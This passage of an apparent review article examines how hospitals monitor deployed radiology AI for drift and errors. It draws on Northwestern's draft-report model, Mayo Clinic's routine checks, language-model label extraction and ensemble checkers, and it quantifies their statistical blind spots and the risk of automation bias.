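Rephrasing tests can run on live cases because they need no labels. Asking a question in six ways takes six model runs. A rise in the flip rate after an update is a good reason to investigate, but a fall could mean that the model has started to ignore the image.

Rerunning the model without the image adds little to live monitoring. If a hospital asks the same question about every patient and the model's output does not vary from run to run, the text-only answer is always the same. When that answer is "no", the share of live answers that match it equals the share of "no" answers, which an output monitor already records. At 2% prevalence, even a model that read every image correctly would match the text-only answer 98% of the time.

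The two-way swap is better suited to re-testing after a change to the model, adapter or prompt. Once a hospital has stored a set of X-rays with known findings, the test can run automatically. A test with 1,000 questions takes at most 3,000 model runs. Lotfinia and colleagues note that the test requires no access to a model's weights, so it also works on a supplier's closed system. But the stored X-rays will gradually stop resembling those of current patients, and someone will have to label new ones.

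Software can also check every draft for cut-off sentences, references to an earlier scan that the model never received, and findings that switch between left and right from the Findings section to the Impression. Once a radiologist signs the final report, RadGraph F1 and CheXbert can automatically score the draft against it. But if the radiologist started from the model's draft, the score partly compares the draft with itself.

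Experts are still needed to find subtle abnormalities that a report missed, to catch a wrong side that is repeated throughout a report, and to judge whether an error could harm the patient. This review is slow. The 8,604 ratings in Lim and colleagues' study would take about 143 hours at one minute each. A hospital that wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong-side errors from 6% to 12% would need to review about 350 drafts from before the change and 350 from after it. Mixing in some reports that radiologists wrote without AI would help show whether the drafts had changed or the reviewers had become stricter.

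## Deployed systems followed over time

Two American hospital groups have published records of AI imaging tools in daily use. Northwestern Medicine, in Illinois, followed a generative VLM for five months. Mayo Clinic has monitored 17 of its own algorithms for longer. None of the 17 is a VLM, but several failed in ways that could affect any imaging tool.

### Northwestern's draft reports

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that drafts reports for every kind of plain X-ray across 12 hospitals. It is small by current standards, with an image encoder of 86 million weights and a language model of 125 million. The model receives a square image with the new X-rays on the right half and an earlier examination of the same body part on the left. The prompt gives the type of examination, the reason for it,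 the time since the earlier one and a radiologist's name. Northwestern trained the model on nearly 4.2 million of its own examinations. The latest dated from June 2022, more than 16 months before the study began in November 2023.

A server produces each draft in about three seconds. Radiologists can load it into their usual dictation software and edit it, or ignore it and dictate as before. Those who use the draft must attest that they interpreted the images themselves. A monitoring database stores the drafts, whether radiologists used them, the final reports and the time taken. Because the server drafts a report even when nobody opens it, the hospital can compare drafts with reports that radiologists wrote without seeing the draft.

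The researchers compared 11,980 readings in which radiologists used a draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had completed just before they first used the tool. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds (p = 0.02). A control group of radiologists who never used the drafts showed no significant change, so a hospital-wide improvement is an unlikely explanation. However, radiologists chose when to use a draft. If they did so more often for simple X-rays, some of the time saved was due to easier cases.

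The time saved also varied widely among radiologists. The average times that Huang and colleagues list for each of the 22 radiologists imply a total saving of about 61 hours, with one person accounting for about 49 of them. Seven of the 22 were slower with the drafts. The link between drafts and faster work stayed significant whichever radiologist the researchers left out, but the average saving is a poor predictor of how much time any one radiologist would save.

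Radiologists reviewed 800 final reports, half of them written with a draft, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy (p = 0.41) or text quality (p = 0.06). These results are evidence only against large differences. If serious errors had doubled from 2% to 4% of reports, a simple comparison of the two groups of 400 would have detected the increase less than half the time. The reviewers also graded reports that radiologists had already corrected, so the ratings reflect the radiologist and the model together and could stay the same if the model got worse but radiologists caught its errors.

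A comparison in the supplement is more informative about drift. The researchers scored drafts for 10,000 examinations held out from the original data and 10,000 from the study period. Radiologists had reported all of these examinations without the model, and the scores measure how closely the drafts match their reports.

| Score | Original data | Study period |
|---|---|---|
| Chest: word overlap (BLEU-4) | 0.218 | 0.126 |
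| Chest: findings (CheXbert) | 0.469 | 0.454 |
| Other X-rays: word overlap (BLEU-4) | 0.176 | 0.057 |
| Other X-rays: findings (CheXbert) | 0.745 | 0.731 |

Word overlap fell by 42% for chest X-rays and 68% for other X-rays, while agreement on findings barely changed. One likely reason for the drop in overlap is that, in live use, Northwestern enters one standard radiologist's name in the prompt for all chest X-rays and another for the rest. This keeps the format uniform, but the drafts no longer imitate the style of the radiologist who wrote the report. A monitor based on word overlap would have raised an alarm over a change that was probably mostly stylistic. The findings scores are less reliable for non-chest X-rays because CheXbert's developers built it for chest reports.

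Five months is too short to show how the model ages, and Huang and colleagues themselves call for longer study of possible drift.

### The shadow test for pneumothorax

From February 5 to April 24, 2024, Northwestern also ran a shadow deployment, in which the software processed live cases without showing its output to clinicians. The software searched the drafts for an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. Its rules excluded patients with chest tubes, recent chest surgery or a known pneumothorax, and drafts that described the finding in terms such as "tiny", "subtle" or "stable".

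The software screened 97,651 examinations and flagged 78, about one a day. According to the radiologists' final reports, 56 of the 78 showed a pneumothorax, and in 30 cases the radiologist had contacted the treating team. The researchers measured sensitivity on the 33 examinations that met the software's rules and in which the radiologist had both reported a pneumothorax and contacted the team. The software had flagged 24 of these, a sensitivity of 72.7%. Specificity was 99.9%. In eight of the nine missed cases, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain.

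With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 56% to 85%. Nearly 100,000 X-rays from 12 hospitals were therefore too few to detect a moderate fall in sensitivity for pneumothorax, and a single hospital would need years to collect as many cases. The test also left out any pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the model missed.

The flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the examination, while radiologists notified the team after a median of 24.5 minutes. Some patients waited much longer. One went home from the emergency department because a preliminary reading had missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. Another patient's team noticed the pneumothorax only after a sudden drop in oxygen level, 11 hours after the X-ray. Huang and colleagues consider these delays preventable. An alert might well have helped, but a shadow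 test can't show whether anyone would have acted on it.

Live running also exposed a delay in the hospital's record system. The software's rules should have excluded six of the flagged patients, but their location or earlier results arrived too late. A replay using the completed records would have excluded all six, so it would not have revealed the delay.

The rules depend on the model's exact wording, so an update could disrupt them without changing what the model detects. If a new version wrote "subtle" more often, for example, the software would flag fewer patients.

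### Edits, addenda and draft use as drift signals

A radiologist who corrects a model's draft report is also judging the model, and this takes no extra expert time. The imaging informatics society SIIM lists tracking clinicians' edits among the monitoring topics for a session at its annual meeting. Northwestern measured edits as the number of words added, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of words in the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other X-rays. These figures fit poorly with the description of the drafts as "95 percent complete" in Northwestern University's *New AI Transforms Radiology With Speed, Accuracy Never Seen Before* (2025). A draft can include nearly everything a report needs and still require rewording, but for a quarter of the chest X-rays the edits came to at least 60% of the draft's length.

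A rise in edits after a scanner replacement or a model update would justify an investigation, but the hospital would first have to rule out a change in the mix of cases. If the two medians were averages, a department where 82% of X-rays were of the chest would have an overall edit rate of 0.37. If that share fell to 50%, the rate would rise to 0.47 with no change in the model. A new radiologist who prefers different phrases could also raise the rate, so a hospital should track edits separately by body part and by radiologist.

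Edit counts share the main weakness of word-overlap scores, which is that they don't measure the clinical importance of a change. In one of Northwestern's published examples, the radiologist changed "has improved" to "is unchanged" in a sentence about fluid in the lungs, a small edit that could affect treatment. A score of clinical content, such as RadGraph F1, partly corrects for this.

Some companies count only important edits. Radiology Partners' *Mosaic Clinical Technologies Acquires Cognita Imaging Inc* (2025) reports that 87–98% of AI-generated results needed "one or fewer clinically significant edits". This standard is generous, because a draft that missed a collapsed lung but was otherwise correct would meet it. The share of results that needed no significant edits would be more useful for safety monitoring.

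A fall in edits is harder to interpret than a rise. The monitor counts the errors that radiologists correct, so the count depends on how many errors the drafts contain and what share of them radiologists catch. The table shows two ways the count could halve.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Before | Better drafts | Less careful reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in drafts | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Share that radiologists correct | 80% | 80% | 40% |
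| Corrections the monitor counts | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Serious errors left in final reports | 20 | 10 | 60 |

The monitor records the same improvement in both cases, but in one, three times as many errors reach patients as before. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. This bias could grow as a model improves, because a radiologist who has approved hundreds of good drafts has less reason to expect a bad one.

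One way to tell the two apart is to measure what share of errors radiologists catch. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a pilot study with three readers, used drafts simulated by GPT-4 and planted one to three errors in half of them. A hospital could do the same with stored cases. If its radiologists caught 40% of the planted errors, 40 corrections per 1,000 live drafts would suggest about 100 serious errors, not 50. The estimate would be rough, because planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own, and people read more carefully when they know they are being tested. Alternatively, a second radiologist could read a random sample of cases without seeing the draft.

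Edits were easier to count in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026). At Changi General Hospital in Singapore, a classifier (not a VLM) suggested findings on 1,054 chest X-rays, and radiologists accepted or rejected each one. They removed at least one suggestion in 46.7% of cases, so they were not simply approving everything, but they added a finding in only 3.1%. The few additions could mean that the classifier missed little, or that radiologists checked its suggestions and searched less for anything else. The second explanation is worth testing because the median time for a normal X-ray fell from two minutes to 12 seconds, though the radiologists may also have been faster because they had read the same images at least four weeks earlier.

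Addenda, the corrections radiologists attach to signed reports, are a closer measure of missed errors. Northwestern found 16 among the 11,980 earlier reports and 17 among those written with a draft. Huang and colleagues interpret this as unchanged quality, but with so few addenda, the data are compatible with anything from a halving to a doubling of the rate. Someone must also notice the error before an addendum is written, often after the patient has returned or had another scan. Addenda are therefore too rare and too late for early warning, though each one deserves a review.

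Draft use is the third signal in Northwestern's database. If radiologists stop opening drafts for one body part, they may have noticed a problem before any statistic shows it. But falling use can also distort the edit rate. Suppose simple and complex cases are equally common, and radiologists change 20% of the words in drafts for simple cases and 60% for complex ones, for an average of 40%. If they then stop using the drafts for complex cases because they no longer trust them, the average drops to 20% and the model appears to have improved. To avoid this, the hospital can score the unused drafts too.

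### CT drafts and newer deployments

Northwestern later extended drafting to CT. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) reports results that Huang's team prepared for a radiology conference. The study included 52,230 CT examinations, mostly of the brain, abdomen and chest, with assisted readings from January to April 2025. Drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report (p = 0.01), and the addendum rate did not differ. This suggests that drafting can save time on more complex scans. The study adds little about drift, because it covers another short period and does not follow up the X-ray model.

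Larger deployments have followed, with results mainly from the companies involved. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners, Mosaic acquire Cognita Imaging*, a large American radiology practice bought the developer of the VLMs that draft its X-ray and head CT results. Hall (2026), in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, interviewed Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of the practice's technology division. Based on eight million reports, Kottler said efficiency rose 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays. The company monitors the AI by using language models to compare the AI's findings with radiologists' reports. Kottler recommends that radiologists review a sample of both the agreements and the disagreements, because reviewing agreements could reveal errors that the radiologist and the AI share.

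Another company, Aidoc, released results for its drafting tool, First Read, on November 30, 2026. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a review of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases in which the reviewer did not know which reports had been written with the tool. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports 45% fewer clinically significant discrepancies for CT and 31% fewer for chest X-rays. The sample is 25 times the size of Northwestern's peer review, so it can reveal much smaller differences. But a relative reduction doesn't show how many errors remain. A 45% drop could be from 20 errors per 1,000 reports to 11, or from 100 to 55.

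These tools are still experimental. Palmer reported in June 2026 that radiology practices were using both companies' products in approved research studies before the FDA had authorised either (*FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*).

### Mayo Clinic's routine checks

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic monitors its 17 algorithms. Most outline or measure organs on CT and MRI scans, and others sharpen or combine images. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week, and one body-composition algorithm accounts for about 8,000 of those runs. The first entered practice in 2019, but systematic monitoring began only in spring 2024. Before that, staff often learned of a failure when a radiologist asked why a result was missing.

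Software reads the labels stored with each image, such as the name of the scan series, to decide which scans go to which algorithm. Staff then watch for two kinds of failure. In a technical failure, the algorithm produces nothing, for example because the computer ran out of memory. In an algorithmic failure, it produces a wrong result, such as an outline around the wrong structure, and a person has to notice the error.

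The checks run on three timescales:

- **Daily:** Software emails technical staff about failed runs and high memory use. Clinicians and imaging specialists file tickets about wrong results.
- **Weekly:** Staff review dashboards of runs, failures, patient characteristics and scanner settings. An alert appears when a new scanner model enters the data or a setting falls outside the range seen before.
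- **Yearly:** Each algorithm has a formal review that combines the year's data with comments from its users. For some algorithms, staff also measure how much the AI's outline overlaps with the version that a specialist corrected.

The weekly review uses control charts, which plot a count against its usual average and an upper and lower limit. Mayo sets the limits for run counts from earlier years' data. A common rule places them three standard deviations from the average. An algorithm that maps nerve pathways in the brain averages 29 runs a week, so its limits under that rule would be about 13 and 45. The chart would show a complete stop within a week. If a problem affected only a third of the scans, the count would drop to about 19 and stay within the limits.

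Rarely used algorithms are harder to monitor. One of Mayo's algorithms runs three times a week on average. If its runs occurred at random, about one week in 20 would have none, so a single week without runs would not be evidence of a fault.

### Four problems, from signal to response

The nerve-mapping algorithm's weekly count fell to zero. Staff noticed the drop in a weekly email and on the control chart, then traced the images back towards the scanner. No series with the expected name was arriving, and the MRI technologists confirmed that the name had changed. The scans were fine, so a monitor of image features would have missed the problem. Support staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until colleagues updated the routing rules.

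An algorithm that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy planning also stopped running, but in this case the scans still had the expected name. The clinician who had championed the algorithm pointed to a recent change in technical infrastructure that made the old routing impossible. Mayo staff learned that another model was already in use for the same purpose, so they formally withdrew the old one rather than rebuild the connection. This freed computing capacity and removed the risk that someone would confuse the two models.

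The third signal came from the image viewer in which radiologists accept, reject or send back the results of some algorithms. One week, the number of these responses for the body-composition algorithm was far above its upper limit. The cause of the rise, which nearly any usage dashboard would have presented as good news, was a new user's mistake. The user wanted the results of a kidney-stone algorithm but, because of how the viewer listed them, had also been responding to the body-composition results. Both algorithms had worked as designed, but the mistake mattered because accepted results can enter the patient's record. Staff explained the correct procedure to the user and revised their training materials.

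The fourth problem took much longer to solve. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing on some scans, so specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch. They filed tickets, but each case looked different. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5% and would have caused little concern on its own.

At the annual review, staff compared all the failed scans with the successful ones. Most failures came from a new type of CT scanner that counts individual X-ray photons, but many scans from the same machines worked. The failures occurred when images were larger than 512 by 512 pixels or slices were thinner than half a millimetre, settings that the new scanners often use. Mayo changed the routing rules to exclude such scans and began work on a new model. The exclusion alone helped, because a failing run could occupy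 the computers for over an hour, longer than a specialist needed to do the job by hand.

An alert for new scanner models is useful in a case like this because it gives staff a date and a group of scans to examine. But blocking the new scanners would have excluded many scans that the algorithm could process.

The four responses were to change a routing rule, withdraw a model, give one person more training, and limit which scans an algorithm received while staff built its successor. None involved retraining the existing model on recent cases. To choose among such responses, a hospital that runs a VLM would need a version log that also records series names, infrastructure changes and who uses the tool.

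### Unnoticed failures and missing comparison groups

The replay studies did not simulate a renamed series or a user who clicked on the wrong result, and a researcher designing a drift test would have little reason to think of either. Watching systems in use is the best way to discover such failures, but it cannot show how many others went undetected.

A chart of Mayo's run counts makes a drop to zero obvious, but it does not show when an algorithm draws a slightly wrong outline. Imaging specialists or radiologists formally review the results of eight of the 17 algorithms. The other nine also have human reviewers, but the system does not record their responses, so a wrong result becomes visible only if someone files a ticket. People tend to file fewer tickets as a tool becomes familiar. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a text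 assistant that a European hospital first tested with 28 physicians and then released to more than 1,000 users, after which the volume of feedback fell. A hospital could be badly mistaken if it took fewer complaints as evidence of fewer errors.

When runs resume after staff correct a routing rule, the rule was almost certainly what had stopped them. It is harder to tell whether the AI caused a change in speed or safety. Cook and colleagues report that the artery outlines took a median of 19 minutes when the AI worked and 44 minutes when it failed. This difference probably overstates the AI's benefit, because failures were concentrated in large, thin-sliced scans, which may take longer to outline anyway.

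A hospital can make a fairer comparison by introducing a tool in stages. Northwestern gave its drafts to one group of radiologists after another, by location and specialty. If a hospital chose the order at random, the groups still waiting would act as a control for the groups already using the tool. It could introduce a model update the same way. A new scanner or a busy winter would then affect both groups and be less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the model.

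## Radiologists' reports and second models as the standard of comparison

Researchers have tested two cheaper substitutes for expert labels. A language model can compare the conclusion of the radiologist's final report with the imaging AI's output, or other image models can judge the same scan. Either method can cover every case, but each makes mistakes that a hospital could easily blame on the AI being monitored. Most of the evidence comes from studies of tools that look for a single condition, not VLMs.

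### How extraction errors distort the score

Suppose 200 of 10,000 scans show a condition. A language model reads the reports and finds all 200, but its specificity is 98%, so it also labels 196 of the 9,800 negative scans as positive. The AI under test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 180 of the 200 real cases and, if its errors are unrelated to the language model's, about 10 of the 196 false ones. Measured against the language model's labels, the AI's sensitivity appears to be 190/396, or 48%.

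| Specificity of the label extraction | False positive labels | AI's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 90% |
| 99.5% | 49 | 73% |
| 99% | 98 | 62% |
| 98% | 196 | 48% |
| 95% | 490 | 30% |

A change in the extraction can therefore look like drift in the AI. If a new report template lowered the extraction's specificity from 99% to 98%, the AI's apparent sensitivity would fall by 14 percentage points, while its apparent specificity would stay at 95%.

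The language model's errors and the AI's may well be related. A scar that resembles a clot could lead the radiologist to write a hedged sentence that the language model misreads, and could also lead the AI to flag the scan falsely. The AI's sensitivity would appear to be 95% if it flagged all 196 wrongly labelled scans and 45% if it flagged none. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* calculated such best and worst cases in simulations. At 10% prevalence, the best and worst estimates of sensitivity for a fairly accurate model could differ by as much as 37 points. For common conditions, label errors distort specificity instead. At 90% prevalence, an extraction that missed 10% of positive reports made a perfect model's specificity appear to be 53%.

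A hospital can remove most of this error with little work when a condition is rare. In the example, someone would need to read the 396 reports labelled positive, without opening the images, and discard the 196 that were labelled wrongly. Checking a sample of the negative reports would show whether the language model also misses cases.

Findings are harder to extract correctly when the wording is hedged. Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development*, used GPT-4o to extract findings from X-ray reports on the collarbone, elbow and thumb. It got 98.6% of labels right, but at their own hospital it recognised uncertainty in only 2 of 9 collarbone reports and 48 of 78 elbow reports that expressed it. Small error rates also add up when a report covers many findings. GPT-4o got all 26 labels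 right in 78.5% of the hospital's collarbone reports. A hospital that checks a VLM's full draft likewise needs to get every finding in a report right.

### Two studies of brain haemorrhage detection

One of the largest tests of a language model's ability to read radiology reports covered 332,809 head CT scans from 37 American radiology practices between December 2023 and May 2024. According to Carey, in *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*, a commercial detector from Aidoc had flagged 13,569 of the scans for bleeding inside the skull. The researchers tested the language model on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists. Radiologists also reviewed 200 of the flagged scans and their reports.

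The language model read 199 of the 200 reports correctly. In 120 cases the report confirmed the detector's flag. Carey's percentages for the other 80 work out to seven bleeds that the radiologist had missed, one misread report, and 72 false flags. Treating the reports as correct would therefore have counted the seven missed bleeds as false flags.

This sample cannot show how many bleeds the detector missed, because the detector had flagged all 200 scans. The sample also gives little information about rare extraction errors. The language model made no mistakes on 79 negative reports, but that result is compatible with an error rate of nearly 4%, twice the rate that halved the AI's apparent sensitivity in the example.

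Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, tested whether several language models are more reliable than one. They cite the earlier study and describe its language model as GPT-4o. Their own data were 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals, processed by a Viz.ai detector. Eight open models and GPT-4o used the same prompt to determine whether the Impression section of each scan's report described an acute bleed.

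Two radiologists then read 1,726 of the Impressions, mostly ones on which the language models' consensus and the detector disagreed. They found 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. An Impression containing only "no change", for example, does not show whether there was a bleed. On the other 1,490, the best open model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 72%, and the smallest was no better than chance. The models would probably do much better on ordinary reports, because this sample consisted mostly of disputed cases.

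The choice of language model also changed the detector's score. Flanders and colleagues measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. The detector scored 0.522 with labels from GPT-4o and 0.571 with labels from a vote of all nine models, although the scans and the detector's answers were identical. A hospital that changed the language model labeling its reports during monitoring could mistake this difference for an improvement in the detector.

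Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group of models is more reliable than a single one, but their evidence is weak. The higher coefficient means that the group agreed more with the detector, possibly because its labels were better or because it shared more of the detector's errors. Two single models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, had the highest AUC (0.78) when measured against the radiologists' reading of the reports.

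Voting also can't fix a mistake that most of the models make. The prompt didn't define "intracranial", and the models often counted swelling or bruising of the scalp as intracranial bleeding. A clearer prompt would probably help more than adding a tenth model.

### Pulmonary embolism at 17 facilities

*Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi et al., 2026) evaluated two Aidoc tools that detect pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. The evaluation used scans from April 2023 to April 2025 in an academic health system with 17 facilities. One tool checks CT scans ordered for a suspected clot, and the other looks for unexpected clots on routine CT scans of the chest and abdomen.

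The researchers drew 500 reports from all 17 facilities. They used 300 to refine GPT-4o's instructions, then tested the instructions unchanged on the other 200. Radiologists supplied the correct labels. With uncertain reports excluded, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92%.

| | Suspected clot | Unexpected clot |
|---|---|---|
| Scans analysed | 30,678 | 37,191 |
| Positive according to the report | 3,279 (10.7%) | 457 (1.2%) |
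| AI sensitivity | 86.8% | 73.5% |
| AI specificity | 99.1% | 99.8% |

If GPT-4o's specificity were 92% on the full set of reports, about 2,400 of its 3,279 positive labels would be false, which would make this comparison unreliable. The AI also could not have matched 86.8% of the labels unless it shared most of GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o must therefore have done much better than 92% on the full set. The 92% is a very rough estimate, because the published percentages imply that about two-thirds of the validation reports were positive and that GPT-4o made about five errors on the 60 to 70 negative ones.

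The AI's sensitivity remains somewhat uncertain because some of the labels may be wrong. The AI failed to flag 433 scans labeled positive. If 100 of those labels were wrong, its true sensitivity would be 89.5%. The result for unexpected clots is even more easily distorted by labeling errors. If one in every 1,000 negative reports were wrongly labeled positive, a true sensitivity of 80% would look like 73.5%. Mansuri and colleagues checked 250 reports for this tool, too few to measure such a small error rate.

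The AI missed small clots most often. Its sensitivity was 99.3% for clots that straddle the main branching point of the lung arteries and 72.9% for those in the smallest branches. Sensitivity would fall at a hospital whose patients began to have smaller clots, even if the software and scanners stayed the same.

Mansuri and colleagues also reported performance by care setting and patient group. For suspected clots, sensitivity was 87.3% in emergency patients, 86.5% in inpatients and 83.7% in outpatients. They pooled data from the 17 facilities and both years, so the study does not show how performance varied between sites or over time. The pooled figure could hide a serious problem at one site. If one facility with an average share of the clots had a sensitivity of 60% and the other 16 had 88.5%, the overall sensitivity would be 86.8%.

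The study also excluded nearly a quarter of the scans for suspected clots because radiologists had reported suboptimal image quality or an uncertain diagnosis. This makes the labels cleaner, but a monitor with the same rule could miss a new scanning protocol that produced more poor images.

*Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring*, in a summary on Aidoc's website, describes a monitor that tracked results over time. It covered 11,999 scans from April 2023 to June 2024, and the reports and the AI disagreed on 3.1%. The monitor counts a change as drift when the disagreement rate stays above its expected range for seven days in a row. It would detect a 2–3% fall in the AI's specificity in about three weeks. A fall in sensitivity would be harder to detect because only 10.7% of the patients had a clot. If sensitivity dropped by ten points, disagreements would rise only from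 3.1% to about 4.2%.

Longer records are scarce. In *Long-term Real-world Performance of a Pulmonary Embolism Detection and Re-prioritization Algorithm*, Xi, Long and colleagues (2025) set out to follow a similar tool for three years at two institutions because its long-term stability was unclear.

### When the report itself is wrong

Even software that extracted every finding from the reports perfectly would reproduce the radiologist's mistakes. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* examined 1,534 heart CT scans, on which radiologists were not primarily looking for lung clots. The AI flagged 27 scans. Text software found a clot mentioned in only 10 of their reports, which would make the other 17 flags look false. When the researchers reread those 17 scans and reports, they confirmed 12 clots. The original radiologist had missed ten of them, and the text software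 had overlooked the other two in the reports. Counting these 12 raised the share of correct flags from 37% to 81%.

Rereading only the scans on which the AI and the radiologist disagree is an efficient way to correct the labels. The trade magazine Respiratory Therapy describes a study at the hospital group Northwell Health that did this with 32,501 scans for suspected clots. The AI and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of the scans, which left about 715 for specialists to judge. The specialists judged the radiologist correct in 88.7% of these cases and the AI correct in 11.3%, or about 80 scans.

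Northwell reports a sensitivity of 99.2% for radiologists using the AI, which is probably too high because nobody reread the scans that both the radiologists and the AI had called negative. If one in 200 of those scans contained a clot, the radiologists' sensitivity would be about 95%, and the AI's would drop from 85% to 81%. Rereading a random sample of 600 of these scans would be a useful check. If none contained a clot, a rate as high as one in 200 would be unlikely.

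### Five models that check a sixth

Other image models can give a second opinion before a report exists. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built the Ensembled Monitoring Model to check a commercial brain haemorrhage detector. It needs only the scan and the detector's answer, so it works on products whose internal workings are secret. It has four steps:

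1. The developers train five neural networks of different designs to detect bleeding, using 18,370 labelled head CT scans from a public collection.
2. Each network gives its own yes-or-no answer for a new scan.
3. Software counts how many of the five agree with the detector.
4. The count tells the radiologist whether to have more, similar or less confidence in the detector's answer.

When the detector reports a bleed, the low-confidence warning appears if two or fewer of the five networks agree. When it reports no bleed, the warning appears only if all five disagree.

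Fang and colleagues tested the system on 2,919 scans, 45% of which showed a bleed. All five networks agreed with the detector in 1,479 cases where it was right and 138 where it was wrong. The paper labels 21 of these 138 cases positive and 117 negative, and its totals add up only if the labels refer to the detector's answers. The detector and all five networks therefore missed the same 117 bleeds.

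All five networks missed 22% of the 532 bleeds that the detector missed, and in each of these cases the radiologist would have received false assurance. If each network had an independent 30% chance of missing such a bleed, all five would miss it about once in 400 cases. Their errors were clearly related, mostly because the bleeds were very faint. Shared training data may also have contributed, since Fang and colleagues don't know whether the detector's developers used the same public collection.

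The benefits depend on prevalence. The table shows the published percentages as cases per 1,000 scans, on the researchers' assumption that a radiologist who sees a warning always reaches the right answer.

| Prevalence | False bleeds corrected | Unneeded warnings about positive answers | Missed bleeds found | Unneeded warnings about negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
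| 15% | 10 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that warnings about negative answers are worthwhile only at 30% prevalence. That threshold seems too strict. At 15%, a radiologist would look more closely at 24 scans and find 11 bleeds that the detector missed, which many departments would consider a good use of time. A more serious weakness is that the warnings flag fewer than one in five of the missed bleeds at any prevalence.

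The researchers suggest that a hospital could also track agreement over time to detect drift, but they did not test this. A new scanner that affected all six models in the same way might leave agreement unchanged. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) also report that the system's performance differed by sex, age and race, so hospitals can't assume that it protects every patient group equally.

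The same danger applies when one VLM checks another, especially if the two share a base model or were trained on the same public X-rays. Combining a small set of expert labels with the checker's judgements, as in prediction-powered monitoring, can show how often the checker is wrong.

### Reports that begin as the AI's draft

In all the report-based studies of deployed tools above, the radiologist could see the AI's result before signing the report. Mansuri and colleagues argue that this mostly favours the AI, because a flag can lead radiologists to confirm a subtle clot they would otherwise have left unreported. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* found evidence that flags change reports. After one hospital introduced an AI tool, the share of routine scans with a reported clot rose from 0.35% to 0.63%. Differences between the patients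 scanned in the two years could also explain part of that rise.

Mansuri and colleagues consider it implausible that a negative AI result would stop a radiologist from reporting a clot they had seen. That is reasonable, but a negative result could still make the radiologist search less carefully and miss a clot.

A radiologist's report depends more on the model when the model drafts it, because any omission the radiologist leaves in the draft counts as agreement. The table shows what happens to 200 findings that are truly present.

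| | Careful editing | Careless editing | Careless editing after drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in the draft | 160 | 160 | 120 |
| Missed findings that the radiologist adds | 36 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 20 of 80 |
| Findings in the final report | 196 | 170 | 140 |
| Draft's true sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Draft's apparent sensitivity | 82% | 94% | 86% |

With careless editing, true sensitivity falls by 20 points but apparent sensitivity falls by only 8, so most of the drift is hidden. Even after the drift, the model appears more sensitive than it did under careful editing.

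Software that checks only a report's text cannot recover findings missing from the report. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, used a language model to look for internal errors, such as a contradiction between the description and the conclusion, in 95,582 reports. Two senior radiologists had found such errors in 4.6% of the reports, and the model detected 99% of those reports. The study did not cover findings absent from the entire report, which only the image would reveal.

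### Blind readings, random audits and follow-up

A second reading by a radiologist who sees neither the AI's output nor the first report removes the dependence most directly, but it is expensive, and the second reader can also be wrong. Mansuri and colleagues point out that radiologists often disagree about subtle clots, so a single rereading would not settle those cases. Several readers could review the disputed scans while one reader reviewed the rest.

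A hospital that already uses drafts could have its software withhold the draft for a random sample of cases and store it for later comparison, while the radiologist dictates the report from scratch. At Northwestern's average times, this would take about four extra hours for 500 reports, compared with about 26 hours for 500 second readings. The reports would be independent of the drafts, although they would still contain the radiologist's errors. Specialists could judge the disagreements between the drafts and the reports. Because the sample is random, collecting enough cases of a rare condition would take months.

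Follow-up can reveal errors that both the AI and the radiologist made. Mansuri and colleagues identified 1,225 patients who had a dedicated clot scan within 30 days of a routine one. The original reports had described a definite or possible clot in 91 of them, and the later scan confirmed a clot in 61. The AI had flagged 42 of those 61. The other 1,134 patients, whose original reports were negative, could have provided a better test for clots that both missed. But Mansuri and colleagues counted the AI's unflagged scans in this group as correct because they matched the original reports, and did not report how many of these patients had a clot on the later scan.

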